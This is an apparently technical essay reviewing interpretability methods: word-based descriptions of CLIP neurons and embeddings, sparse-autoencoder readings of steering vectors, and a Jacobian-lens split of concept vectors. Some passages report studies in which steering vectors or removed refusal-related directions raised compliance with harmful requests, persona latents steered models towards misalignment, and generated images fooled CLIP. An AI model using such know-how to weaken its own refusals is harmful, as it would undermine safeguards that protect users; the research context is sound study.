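The words do have some support from outside the fit. They generally match the ten images on which a neuron's effect is largest. For example, neuron 2914 responds to cars and boats. The two text pools also sometimes agree. For neuron 974, the single words include "runners" and "races" with positive weights and "dolphin" with a negative one. The descriptions include a race with a negative weight and a hammerhead shark among other sea creatures with a positive one. The signs are reversed, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the two fits may simply have used opposite signs. Both then set races against sea animals. (The fourth word is "expiration".)

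Gandelsman and colleagues also used the words to fool CLIP. To get an image of a dog classified as a deer, they took the 100 neurons most relevant to telling the two apart and combined the weights in their word lists. A language model then wrote image descriptions using the top 25 words, and an image generator produced images from the descriptions. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 dog images as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons and 3.3 when they were the words most similar to the difference between the classes. For four other pairs of classes, between 5 and 8 images in 100 fooled CLIP, more than with any alternative.

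That is good evidence that the lists contain real information about the model. But the attack pools the lists of 100 neurons, so it doesn't test whether four words are enough to describe one neuron, and there are signs that they aren't. Gandelsman and colleagues note that the top 50 images for a neuron start to include concepts its four texts don't cover. Another application, which outlines objects in images, performs well but uses the neurons' directions without the words.

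A follow-up on an older type of image encoder gives more of the numbers. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, found that a single direction per neuron was not enough there:

| Directions kept per neuron | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% |
| 2 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 70.0% |
| Full model | 70.7% |

They therefore split each neuron's effect by attention head. One direction for each neuron-head pair must give the full 70.7%, because within one head a neuron can only add multiples of a fixed vector. The loss therefore comes from fitting these directions to words, not from reducing many directions to one.

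Bu and Gandelsman fit 64 words to each pair and print three with their weights. For one pair, the images with the largest effect show butterflies on clothing, and the printed words are "butterfly" (2.64), "roses" (−1.17) and "grizzlies" (0.91). They note that nothing like "clothing" appears in the decomposition, so even the unprinted words don't describe what distinguishes this pair from the butterfly neuron it belongs to. Another neuron responds to images of routers, but its three printed words are "kobe" (1.00), "alfa" (−0.98) and "redmond" (0.91). These weights are so close in magnitude that no word stands out, and the choice of three is almost arbitrary.

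### Images as sums of concepts

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes a whole image by writing its vector as a sum of a few concepts from a vocabulary of 15,000. The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates.

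Before fitting, they correct for the "modality gap". CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate cones in the shared space, so no sum of texts with positive weights can reach the images. They subtract the average image vector from the images and the average concept vector from the concepts, and rescale everything to length one. With z as the centred image vector and C as the matrix of centred concepts, they then choose weights w to minimise

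‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

where no weight may be negative and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights. A higher λ gives fewer concepts. They forbid negative weights because it is unclear what the opposite of "tiger" would be. To get back a vector that can replace the original, they add the average image vector and rescale again.

At its usual settings, the method describes an image with 5 to 20 concepts, and the example figure shows the top seven. Participants in a user study rated these descriptions as more relevant to the image and more informative than those of two earlier methods.

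The sums are poor copies of the original vectors. Bhalla and colleagues found that sums built from their vocabulary were often no closer to the originals in cosine similarity than sums built from 15,000 random directions. In zero-shot classification, however, the words did far better than the random directions and came close to the original vectors on several datasets. With 20 to 35 concepts, accuracy was 66% on a set of scenes, compared with 67% for the original vectors, and 86% on a set of objects, compared with 90%.

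Even a perfect choice of concepts can leave a large residual. To check whether CLIP's vectors add up as the method assumes, the authors placed two images in opposite corners of a blank one and fitted the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two originals' vectors. The right answer is known and has exactly two terms, but the cosine between the fit and the combined image's vector was about 0.76, so the two parts explained roughly 58% of the squared length. For pairs of texts, the cosine was 0.88, or 77% of the squared length. The authors count this as preliminary evidence that CLIP is linear, because both weights were close to one half. That seems fair, though shrinking two pictures onto a blank background probably changes the vector too.

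### Why accuracy survives a poor copy

A zero-shot classifier uses only the inner products between the image embedding and the embeddings of the class names. With 100 classes, the differences between these scores depend on at most 99 of the embedding's 512 dimensions, so removing everything in the other 413 would not change any prediction.

The way SpLiCE chooses its weights protects the predictions further. At the minimum of the formula above, the inner product of the residual with a concept is exactly λ if the sum uses that concept, and at most λ if it doesn't. Suppose that the class names are themselves in the vocabulary, and that the class with the highest score under the short sum is one of the concepts in it. Putting the residual back would then raise that class's score by λ and no other class's score by more, so the same class would still win, however long the residual is. (Actual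 tests use whole sentences and add the average image back, so this holds only approximately.)

Zero-shot accuracy therefore gives little information about the residual when the class names are in the vocabulary. Accuracy should fall when they are missing, and Bhalla and colleagues report such a loss on ImageNet, where many classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, a duck that no common one- or two-word phrase describes. Accuracy rose significantly when they added the class names to the vocabulary.

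Other results in the paper are similarly insensitive. A classifier trained on CLIP vectors for CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes, was 97% accurate on the original vectors, 97% on sums of 117 concepts and 96% on sums of three. With 512 concepts per image, SpLiCE fully recovered the original zero-shot accuracy. Almost any large vocabulary would be expected to do the same, because 512 independent directions are enough to reproduce any vector in 512 dimensions.

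### Is the missing part noise?

Bhalla and colleagues believe that the sums miss only non-semantic information. They argue that CLIP encodes both the content of an image and "noise" such as lighting and camera orientation. SpLiCE aims to encode only the content, so it gets low cosine similarity and high accuracy.

This explanation fits the zero-shot results, but so does any other account of the residual, for the reasons above. It also fits poorly with some of the paper's own examples. The concepts for one photograph include "macro shot" and those for another include "blackandwhite bw", which the authors cite as evidence that CLIP encodes perspective, lighting and colour. So the vocabulary does describe some of the supposed noise, and it often can't describe the species of a duck, which is surely content.

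One could test the claim directly:

- Train a classifier on the residuals alone to predict the species, the number of objects or their positions. If the residual is noise, it should do no better than chance.
- Photograph the same scene under different lighting and from different angles. The residual should change and the concepts should stay the same.
- Exchange the residuals of two unrelated images. Searches by caption should still find the right image.

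The retest by Peirone and colleagues comes closest to such evidence. On ImageNet, SpLiCE's reconstructions scored 42.9%, compared with 61.9% for the original vectors, and kept only 51% of the original predictions. On a set of flower photographs, they kept 26%. The loss was also large in retrieval, where captions describe whole scenes. Given an image from Flickr30k, CLIP ranked a correct caption first 67.2% of the time with the original vectors and 36.4% with the reconstructions. Peirone and colleagues were promoting a rival method, GRACE, but it also lost a good deal, scoring 48.0% on ImageNet. The information lost in these tests was probably not all noise.

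In a test on videos with a different model, however, the concept weights lost little that mattered for judging how similar two videos were. Similarity scores based on SpLiCE's weights had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.52 for scores based on the full vectors. GRACE's weights reached 0.56.

The residual may also hold things that CLIP uses but that are missing from the vocabulary. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on CLIP and looked for latents that contributed strongly to a prediction but matched none of the expected labels. It found hundreds of surprising ones, many linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns, writing in the image or quirks of the dataset. Some of these would match one of SpLiCE's 15,000 concepts, which do pick up writing on signs, but a component can matter to the output without having an obvious name.

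When Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE to set the weight of "glasses" to zero in photographs of faces, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit is precise, but they made it on the reconstruction, which leaves out the residual. If the residual also carries information about glasses, the same edit to the full vector would remove less of that information.

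### Closer copies with looser names

Later methods reconstruct CLIP's vectors much better by learning the dictionary from data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, find the directions along which the image vectors vary most and rotate them so that each image depends mainly on a few. On ImageNet images, their reconstructions had a substantially higher cosine similarity to the original vectors than SpLiCE's did with a similar number of concepts.

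The two counts measure different things, however, because Zhao and colleagues describe every image by its weights on the same 50 directions, chosen to fit the whole dataset, while SpLiCE picks a different handful of words for each image. The learned directions also have no names, so someone has to label them afterwards. One direction's labels are "Picture with two drumsticks", bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. It presumably stands for thin, straight objects, but that description isn't among the labels. The sum of learned directions leaves out less of the vector than SpLiCE's sum of words does, but labelling the directions loses more of their meaning.

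Zhao and colleagues also prove that a fixed vocabulary must leave an error if the true concepts are not combinations of its entries, even when a combination can have any number of terms and negative weights. SpLiCE's 15,000 concepts almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, so its residual is more likely to come from using few terms and only positive weights than from this limit.

*SCoCCA* (2026), which also learns its concepts, reports an even closer reconstruction, with a cosine of 0.99 and a relative error of 0.02. The two figures are consistent, since 1 − 0.99² is about 0.02. CLIP's vectors can therefore be described by concepts without large residuals.

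Users of SpLiCE still accept imprecise reconstructions. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies the method to vectors that represent places on Earth, states that perfect recovery is not the goal, and counts a cosine "substantially above 0" as reasonable. This is a weak standard, because in SpLiCE's original setting the best ten of 15,000 random directions would give a cosine of roughly 0.5 with an arbitrary vector.

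Peirone and colleagues use a measure that ignores the residual. They add up the largest k weights in an image's or video's description, call the total the "cumulative reconstruction mass", and conclude that GRACE achieves "near-perfect reconstruction with few concepts". But GRACE's weights always sum to one, so the total measures how concentrated the weights are, regardless of how accurate the reconstruction is. When the vocabulary was reduced from the full 2,139 concepts to 79, the mass of the top 50 rose from 0.73 to 1.00, while the correlation with human judgements of similarity fell from 0.56 to 0.42.

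## Steering vectors read through a feature dictionary

To build a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, researchers usually take pairs of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, record the activation at one layer for each, and average the differences:

v = average of (a₊ − a₋)

Any other difference between the two sets of prompts also ends up in v. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) cites a "happiness" vector that also made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. To see what such a vector contains before using it, one can run it through an SAE's encoder and read the labels of the largest latents, since it lies in the same space as the activations.

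### The same reading for a vector of zeros

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) was the first close test of this method. Its main example was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. Mayne et al. built the vector from 290 multiple-choice questions, each paired once with the corrigible answer and once with the other. One question asks whether the model consents to being less helpful to users who don't pay. They used layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, where the vector steered best, and a *Gemma Scope* SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 173 are active on average.

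For comparison, they ran a vector of zeros through the same encoder. These are the five largest latents for the corrigibility vector:

| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 12695 | 22.6 | not in its top five |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

Latents 4888 and 15603 also came first for the six other behaviours tested, including sycophancy and refusal, so we can learn almost nothing about corrigibility from the list.

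The encoder's bias causes this, because steering vectors are so much shorter than ordinary activations that the bias dominates the result. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations all share a component that points strongly away from latent 4888, and the SAE has learned a bias of about +86 to cancel it. Subtracting a₋ from a₊ removes this component, but the encoder still adds the 86.

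### 67% explained, with the wrong label

Even with a better-matched bias, an SAE couldn't give features negative weights, which a difference between two sets of activations needs for whatever was stronger in the second set. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the latents active on either set of corrigibility prompts were more active on the negative ones. Among the 100 latents whose activation differed most, between 44 and 58 had a negative difference, depending on the behaviour. SpLiCE doesn't allow negative weights either, but in a steering vector they would represent about half of the content.

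The encoder can also replace a negative term for one latent with a positive term for another. Latent 14004 fires strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. Latent 3517 rarely fires on either set of prompts, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of 14004, so a vector that points away from 14004 points towards 3517. The SAE therefore gives 14004 a weight of zero and 3517 a positive weight.

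To see how good such a fit can look, let d₁ and d₂ be the unit vectors for features 14004 and 3517, and suppose the true vector is v = −d₁.

1. The inner product of v with d₁ is −1, so a non-negative fit can't use d₁.
2. The inner product of v with d₂ is 0.82, so the fit uses d₂ with a weight of 0.82. This explains 0.82², or 67%, of the squared length.
3. The residual is −d₁ − 0.82d₂. Its inner product with d₁ is −1 + 0.67 = −0.33, which is still negative, so d₁ stays out.

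The one-term description has a cosine of 0.82 with the vector. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the best of 16,384 random directions would explain less than 1%, so this fit easily passes the test against chance. It also explains more than the meta-SAE does for a typical latent. Yet the concept in the description had no part in producing the vector, so a high explained share doesn't guarantee a correct description. With a full dictionary, other latents that point away from 14004 could raise the share further without the fit ever including 14004.

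Allowing negative weights solves this example, because the fit then returns −1 times d₁, which explains the whole vector. But if the vector lies halfway between −d₁ and d₂, either direction alone explains 91% of it, and a little noise decides whether the label is "less 14004" or "more 3517". Mayne and colleagues suggest that both labels may be right in different contexts. Adding the vector suppresses 14004 where that feature is already active, and may activate 3517 where it isn't. In that case the vector's meaning depends on the activations it is added to.

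### Steering with the reconstruction

Mayne and colleagues examined the encoder's output but didn't steer with the reconstructed vectors. They cite two informal studies that did. *Activation Steering with SAEs* (Conmy and Nanda, 2024) decomposed two vectors from GPT-2 XL. The reconstructed "wedding" vector steered slightly worse than the original, while for anger, a single latent worked better than the whole vector. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) studied task vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation without examples in the prompt. The reconstructed task vectors did significantly worse than the originals on tasks such as English-to-Spanish translation.

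They couldn't get gradient pursuit, which is related to matching pursuit and also doesn't use the encoder, to work without modifications. (A follow-up post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, reports some success with it and its variants on simple tasks.) Instead, they started from the encoder's output and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to improve the model's performance on the task. This cut about 100 latents to between 8 and 15, many of which they judged to be related to the task. The cleaned vectors matched or beat the originals.

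This procedure is a good way to find latents that perform a task, but it is weaker evidence about what the original vector contained. It optimizes the sum for task performance rather than similarity to the vector, and a sum that performs better than the original must differ from it in a way that affects performance. The anger latent has the same limitation.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, builds a steering vector from decoder directions instead of starting with an existing vector. The method adds the directions one at a time, with positive or negative weights. At each step, it picks the direction expected to bring the model's pattern of active latents closest to the pattern on some target texts. Morise used it to make Llama 3.1-8B ask particular kinds of question, such as questions about evidence or about alternatives. For four of the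 seven kinds, more than 90% of the questions were of the intended kind at the best setting. Signed sums can therefore steer a model, but *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), which steers with similar sums, cautions that such success doesn't establish that a naturally active latent stands for one meaningful concept.

### Subtracting after the decomposition

Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results. The SAE then sees only the kind of input it was trained on, and the weights can be negative. Because the decoder is linear, this gives an exact account of the steering vector:

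v = Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ⁺ − z̄ⱼ⁻) dⱼ + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

Here z̄ⱼ⁺ and z̄ⱼ⁻ are the average activations of latent j on the two sets of prompts, dⱼ is its decoder direction, and ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the average residuals. The decoder's offset cancels. The last term is what the dictionary leaves out, and anyone who can compute the first term can also compute this one. It may be large relative to v even for a good SAE, because v is small compared with the activations and the two residuals need not cancel. Mayne and colleagues count the two sources of SAE error as a drawback of the proposal.

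Work on personas and character traits often uses only the first term. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, ranks latents by the difference in their average activation and keeps the top positive and negative ones for each trait. This ranking doesn't require reconstructing the trait's vector, so researchers can name a trait's latents without learning how much of the vector they cover.

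The selection can discard most of the latents. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a model's default assistant with characters it plays and characters in its stories. At the middle layer they studied, they kept 225 of 31,357 latents, or 0.7%. These latents were active consistently, distinguished the settings and had a clear effect when used for steering. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad data. It classified by hand the 200 latents whose activation had risen most and the 200 whose activation had fallen most. Most had no apparent connection to alignment and concerned things like prompt structure. The paper selected about 30 latents per model for steering. Both filters are reasonable ways to find latents worth testing, but the selected latents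 describe only the part of the difference that fits the topic.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports ten latents that steer GPT-4o towards or away from misaligned behaviour. The change in one of them, "toxic persona", perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is strong evidence that the latent tracks misalignment, even if it explains only a very small share of a persona vector. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trains a dictionary on a model before and after fine-tuning that causes misalignment, then compares its latents with persona vectors. The closest latent had cosines of 0.171 and 0.175 with two of these vectors, so it explains about 3% of the squared length of each. Steering with it still changed several misaligned behaviours. Earlier work had found cosines approaching 0.4, which corresponds to nearly 16% of squared length.

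Published shares of explained variance don't always apply to the vector being labelled. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) subtract a model's average activation when playing many roles from its average activation as the default assistant. They interpret the resulting axis by comparing it with vectors for 240 traits, and find "transparent" and "grounded" at one end and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" at the other. Showing both ends avoids the sign problem. They also report that 4 to 19 components explain 70% of the variance among role vectors, and that the components of this "persona space" explain 19% to 34% of the variance of activations in ordinary chats. Neither figure measures how much of the axis the trait names cover.

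*SelectTTRL* (2026) does give a breakdown for its own direction, the average difference between correct and incorrect answers, which it uses to rank questions for further training. About 57% of the contribution to the ranking came from the SAE's residual, 48% from all the latents together and −5% from the decoder's offset. The paper presents five latents, which respond to features such as intermediate conclusions and final answers. Switching off any one of them lowered accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition from 30% to between 20% and 27%, a loss of only one to three answers. The paper acknowledges that the interpretable latents don't explain the ranking by themselves.

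### Dictionaries trained on steering vectors

Hiramatsu and colleagues train a new dictionary on differences between activations, so that steering vectors resemble its training data. They match each activation from the positive texts with its nearest neighbour from the negative texts, subtract, and train an SAE with only 16 latents on the differences. When they rescaled the usual difference-of-means vector and passed it through the SAE, the reconstruction had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original, so it captures at most 92% of the original's squared length.

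This sounds far better than the earlier attempts, but the test is also much easier because the vector is close to an average of the differences the SAE was trained on. Even a single direction along that average would probably score well. The 0.96 also comes from a sum of 9 to 14 latents. Two to seven of these remained for each model and layer after filtering for relevance, overlap and a clear steering effect, and these are the ones with published labels.

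The weights are still non-negative, but this matters less here because something consistently weaker in the positive texts can get its own latent. It remains unclear whether that latent means more of one thing or less of another.

The best evidence for the labels comes from an experiment on "unsafe" vectors, made by subtracting safe answers from unsafe ones. The dictionary contained latents for declining a request or calling it illegal, which suggested that part of the vector opposed its intended effect. Removing one such direction raised a score for compliance with harmful requests from 0.057 to 0.352 in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.014 to 0.084 in the middle layer of Llama 3.1-8B. The change was small in later layers. At least one labeled direction therefore had the predicted effect, but most had no comparable test.

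The number of parts depends on the size of the dictionary. With 16, 32, 64 and 128 latents, the same procedure gave 7, 8, 18 and 33 labelled directions for one vector. A different random seed gave broadly similar topics but not the same list. Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim that the decomposition is unique.

### Useful latents below the cut

Even with the right signs, the highest-ranked latents need not be the ones that steer the model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four ways of ranking latents, including by difference in average activation. On Gemma 2 2B, the paper combined the top 50 latents with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

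With 32 random draws, a few would probably win by luck. But Liu and colleagues also found several low-ranked latents with directions very similar to that of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate positive from negative activations. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar latents and only some of them score highly. Replacing part of the top-ranked set with close neighbours of its leading members improved steering in nearly every test, mostly by less than two percentage points and at most by 4.5. They infer that some low-ranked latents steer strongly, but they tested latents only in groups.

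Keeping more terms doesn't solve the problem. Using ten times as many latents to make the model's output less toxic lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the ranking. Irrelevant latents also appear at the top of the list. For the same task, the five latents with the largest differences in average activation were labelled as creativity in the arts, differing values in relationships, medical test results, anger and sexual vulgarity. A latent for "profanity and strong negative emotions" was not among them and appeared only as a neighbour of the anger and sexual vulgarity latents.

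## Concept vectors of which sixteen terms capture 6 to 7 percent

Some low-ranked latents steer a model strongly, so a term's size in a decomposition is an uncertain guide to its effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) splits concept vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a sum of sixteen word-related directions and a remainder. The sixteen terms capture only 6 to 7% of the variance, compared with the 55% that a meta-SAE captures with four. Yet swapping these terms for another concept's often made the model name that other concept, while swapping the remainder almost never did.

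### The Jacobian lens

The directions come from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The direction for "spider" is the one along which a small push most raises the model's tendency to say "spider", now or later in the text, averaged over many texts. It takes three steps to compute:

1. Take the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and work out how a tiny change to it would alter the final-layer activation at that position and at each later one. These derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian.
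2. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix per layer, J_ℓ.
3. Multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token.

In symbols, with h for activations and t′ for the current position or any later one:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. If we ignore the final normalisation, its inner product with a small change to the activation gives the average change in that token's score. Averaging removes effects specific to one text, so the vector represents a general tendency to produce that token.

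Unlike SAE latents, these directions come with names, which often make sense. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

### J-space and the split

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of terms. They define J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, where the weights are non-negative and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a vector is the nearest such sum, which they approximate with gradient pursuit.

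A concept vector is the model's activation just before it replies to "Tell me about" the concept, minus the average over 100 other concepts. A sum of sixteen J-lens vectors, fitted to the concept vector, captures 6 to 7% of it. This figure is the median over concepts and over the middle layers, where the lens gives meaningful words. It corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 between the sum and the concept vector.

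Gurnee and colleagues' text does not compare the fit for concept vectors with one that uses random vectors, so it is unclear whether 6 to 7 percent is more than chance. They do make this comparison for ordinary activations. After about 25 terms, adding another J-lens vector typically helps no more than adding another random one, and the variance explained beyond the random fit never exceeds 10 percent.

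Fletcher and colleagues' limit for noise gives a rough idea of how much sixteen terms could explain by chance, but it depends on the width of the activations, which isn't public for Sonnet 4.5. With 65,536 directions, sixteen terms can explain at most about 9% of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, 5% in 8,192 and 2.5% in 16,384. The 6 to 7% captured for concept vectors could therefore be below the limit for noise or well above it. A better control would be to refit the same concept vectors after applying one random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which preserves the angles between them. Gurnee and colleagues already use this control in a test of attention heads.

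### Swapping each part

In the main test, the model chooses an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. If it was going to say "soccer", the experimenters replace the soccer component of its activations with an equal amount of another item, such as rugby. A swap succeeds if the new item moves from outside the model's top ten outputs into the top five. Swaps succeeded on 88% of trials with the J-lens vectors themselves, 59% with the sixteen-term parts of the concept vectors, and 5% with the remainders.

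Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length, so these figures don't measure each part's share of the effect in the original vector. The J-space part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector and the remainder is nearly as long as the whole, so the J-space part has to be lengthened almost fourfold to match the remainder. At their original lengths, the J-space part would supply most of the effect only if it were about four times as effective per unit of length as the remainder.

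In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, injected either the J-space part of a concept vector or the remainder, and asked the model what it noticed. The model correctly reported the concept nearly as often with the J-space part as with the J-lens vector. It rarely did so with the remainder, even at strengths several times larger.

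### How much follows from the definition

A J-lens vector is, by construction, the direction that most raises the average score of its word. With least-squares weights, the remainder is perpendicular to all sixteen vectors in the fit. If "rugby" is one of the sixteen terms for the rugby concept, then adding the remainder has, to first order and on average, no effect on the score for "rugby". This holds only roughly, because gradient pursuit approximates the least-squares weights and a concept's own word isn't always among the terms. A low success rate for the remainder is therefore expected from how the vectors are defined.

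The experiment could still have failed, because the lens is a linear approximation averaged over unrelated texts, while the model is nonlinear and the test uses particular prompts. The result shows that the approximation is good enough to predict what the model will name, but the other 93% of each concept vector may still matter for other things.

Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the remainder swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer, and the 5% fell to zero. They conclude that the remainder's small effect had passed through J-space. But in the last layers, the J-lens vectors almost coincide with the directions that produce the output. Holding a word's coordinate fixed there would prevent the swap from making the model output that word, whether or not the effect had passed through J-space in earlier layers.

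A test with a different output avoids much of this problem. Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions that need an unstated intermediate, such as a question about China that never names the country. They built a vector for each intermediate from other prompts that imply it, then fitted 25 J-lens vectors to it, which explained about 10 to 15% of the variance. They then swapped one intermediate for another and checked whether the model's top answer changed to match. The answer and the intermediate are different words, so the remainder's success rate no longer follows from the definition.

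| What they swap | Names the new item (top five) | Gives the new answer (top one) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Here the remainder succeeds on 28% of trials, nearly half as often as the J-space part. Its success rate drops to 6% when the experimenters hold the coordinates of the intermediate fixed, which supports the view that most of the remainder's effect on these questions passes through J-space in later layers. This is better evidence than the drop to zero in the naming test, because there the experimenters held the coordinates of the answer fixed. If so, the remainder still contributes, since later layers can use it to recompute the concept and write it into J-space.

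In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Nanda (2026) finds the evidence for such a store of intermediate results compelling but considers the J-lens an imperfect approximation of the store. Nanda and two students repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and got a "weak but positive" effect for swaps in the naming test. On questions with an intermediate result, swapping the answer's direction always worked better than swapping the intermediate's. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose directions are closely related. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate, perhaps because of an error or because Qwen is weaker. Nanda doesn't list the split into a J-space part and a remainder among the repeated experiments.

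### How a small part can have a large effect

As in the example of forty-two directions, a part's share of the effect can differ greatly from its share of the variance. If p is the J-space part of a vector v, r is the remainder, and g is the direction to which some later quantity is sensitive, then

share of effect = (g · p) / (g · v)

If g is perpendicular to r, p produces the whole effect, however short p is. When the output is the score of a word in the fit, the average g is that word's J-lens vector, which is why the remainder does so badly in the naming test. For other outputs, g points in a different direction and p's share of the effect changes.

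The model's weights can also amplify some directions more than others. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of equal length into the next MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. In the middle layers, the output for J-lens vectors was up to about ten times as long as for random directions. Suppose the J-space part, p, carries 6.5% of a concept vector's squared length, and the MLP amplifies it ten times as much as the remainder, r, which it treats like a random direction. The relative squared lengths of the two outputs are then 0.065 × 100 = 6.5 and 0.935, so p supplies 87% of the total. This is only an illustration, because an MLP is nonlinear and r may contain other directions that the MLP amplifies.

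*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, showing that the lens favours directions that grow from layer to layer and have consistent effects across positions and texts. Measurements on open models confirmed this. But the directions of highest variance also had surprisingly large effects compared with random ones, so high variance does not imply that a direction has no effect. On Qwen3-14B, the highest-variance directions matched the J-lens after the first five.

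### What the remainder does

The best evidence that the remainder matters comes from another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, in which the model reads text broken into lines of roughly equal length. When asked how long a line is, the model answers "46", and number words appear in the J-lens. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changes the answer to "65". When asked to continue the text, the model breaks its lines at about the right place, but no number words appear in the lens, and the same swap doesn't move the break. The count that controls the line breaks must therefore lie outside what the lens captures. The pattern held across eleven passages.

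A similar experiment used passages in Spanish and other languages. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. This is weaker evidence about the remainder because the swap was applied only to the question, so the model could still have identified the language from the passage's unchanged activations.

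Gurnee and colleagues also tested directly what the remainder contains. They built probes for properties such as verb tense and removed the J-space part from each. Text written in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. An instruction to imagine the past tense raised the word in the ranking but left the probe almost unchanged. So the remainder holds information about the text's actual properties, which the model needs to continue the text.

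Removing J-space content shows which abilities depend on it. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the activation's component along the ten most active J-lens vectors, excluding those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate dropped to near zero, and summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. The experiment removes content at its natural size, so rescaling can't explain the loss in reasoning. The rest of the activation is enough for a good deal of what a language model does.

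The remainder also seems to do some of the arithmetic. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in turn, and swapping 42 for 63 makes the model favour 70. But swapping the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues traced contributions through the whole calculation, most of the influence on the output came from the remainders rather than the named words. They call the named part the "verbalizable skeleton" of the computation.

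The relations between concepts may also lie outside J-space. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether J-space records which entity fills which role, such as giver or receiver. On Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-12B, probes trained on J-space generally did no better than probes trained on a matched random subspace. Over a wide range of settings, the J-space probe's accuracy was at most 0.645, compared with 0.678 to 0.724 for the random subspace. If "dog", "man" and "bite" were all active, we could not tell from the list of words who bit whom.

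The model may also be able to put some of the remainder into words as easily as the J-space part, since J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens. "Tchaikovsky" takes several tokens, and swapping the J-lens vector of its first token doesn't change the model's answer about the composer's nationality. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built vectors for whole words from passages in which the word was about to appear. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these vectors changed the answer from Russian to German. For such concepts, the remainder left by the J-lens can contain what the model uses to answer.

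In an informal comment on the work, Viswanath describes planting one concept inside J-space and another outside it. The model named only the first, but a natural-language autoencoder, trained to describe activations in text, identified both. Viswanath also found that reports improved smoothly as J-space grew, with no sharp boundary between what the model could and couldn't report. This fits with Gurnee and colleagues' description of the choice of k as "somewhat arbitrary".

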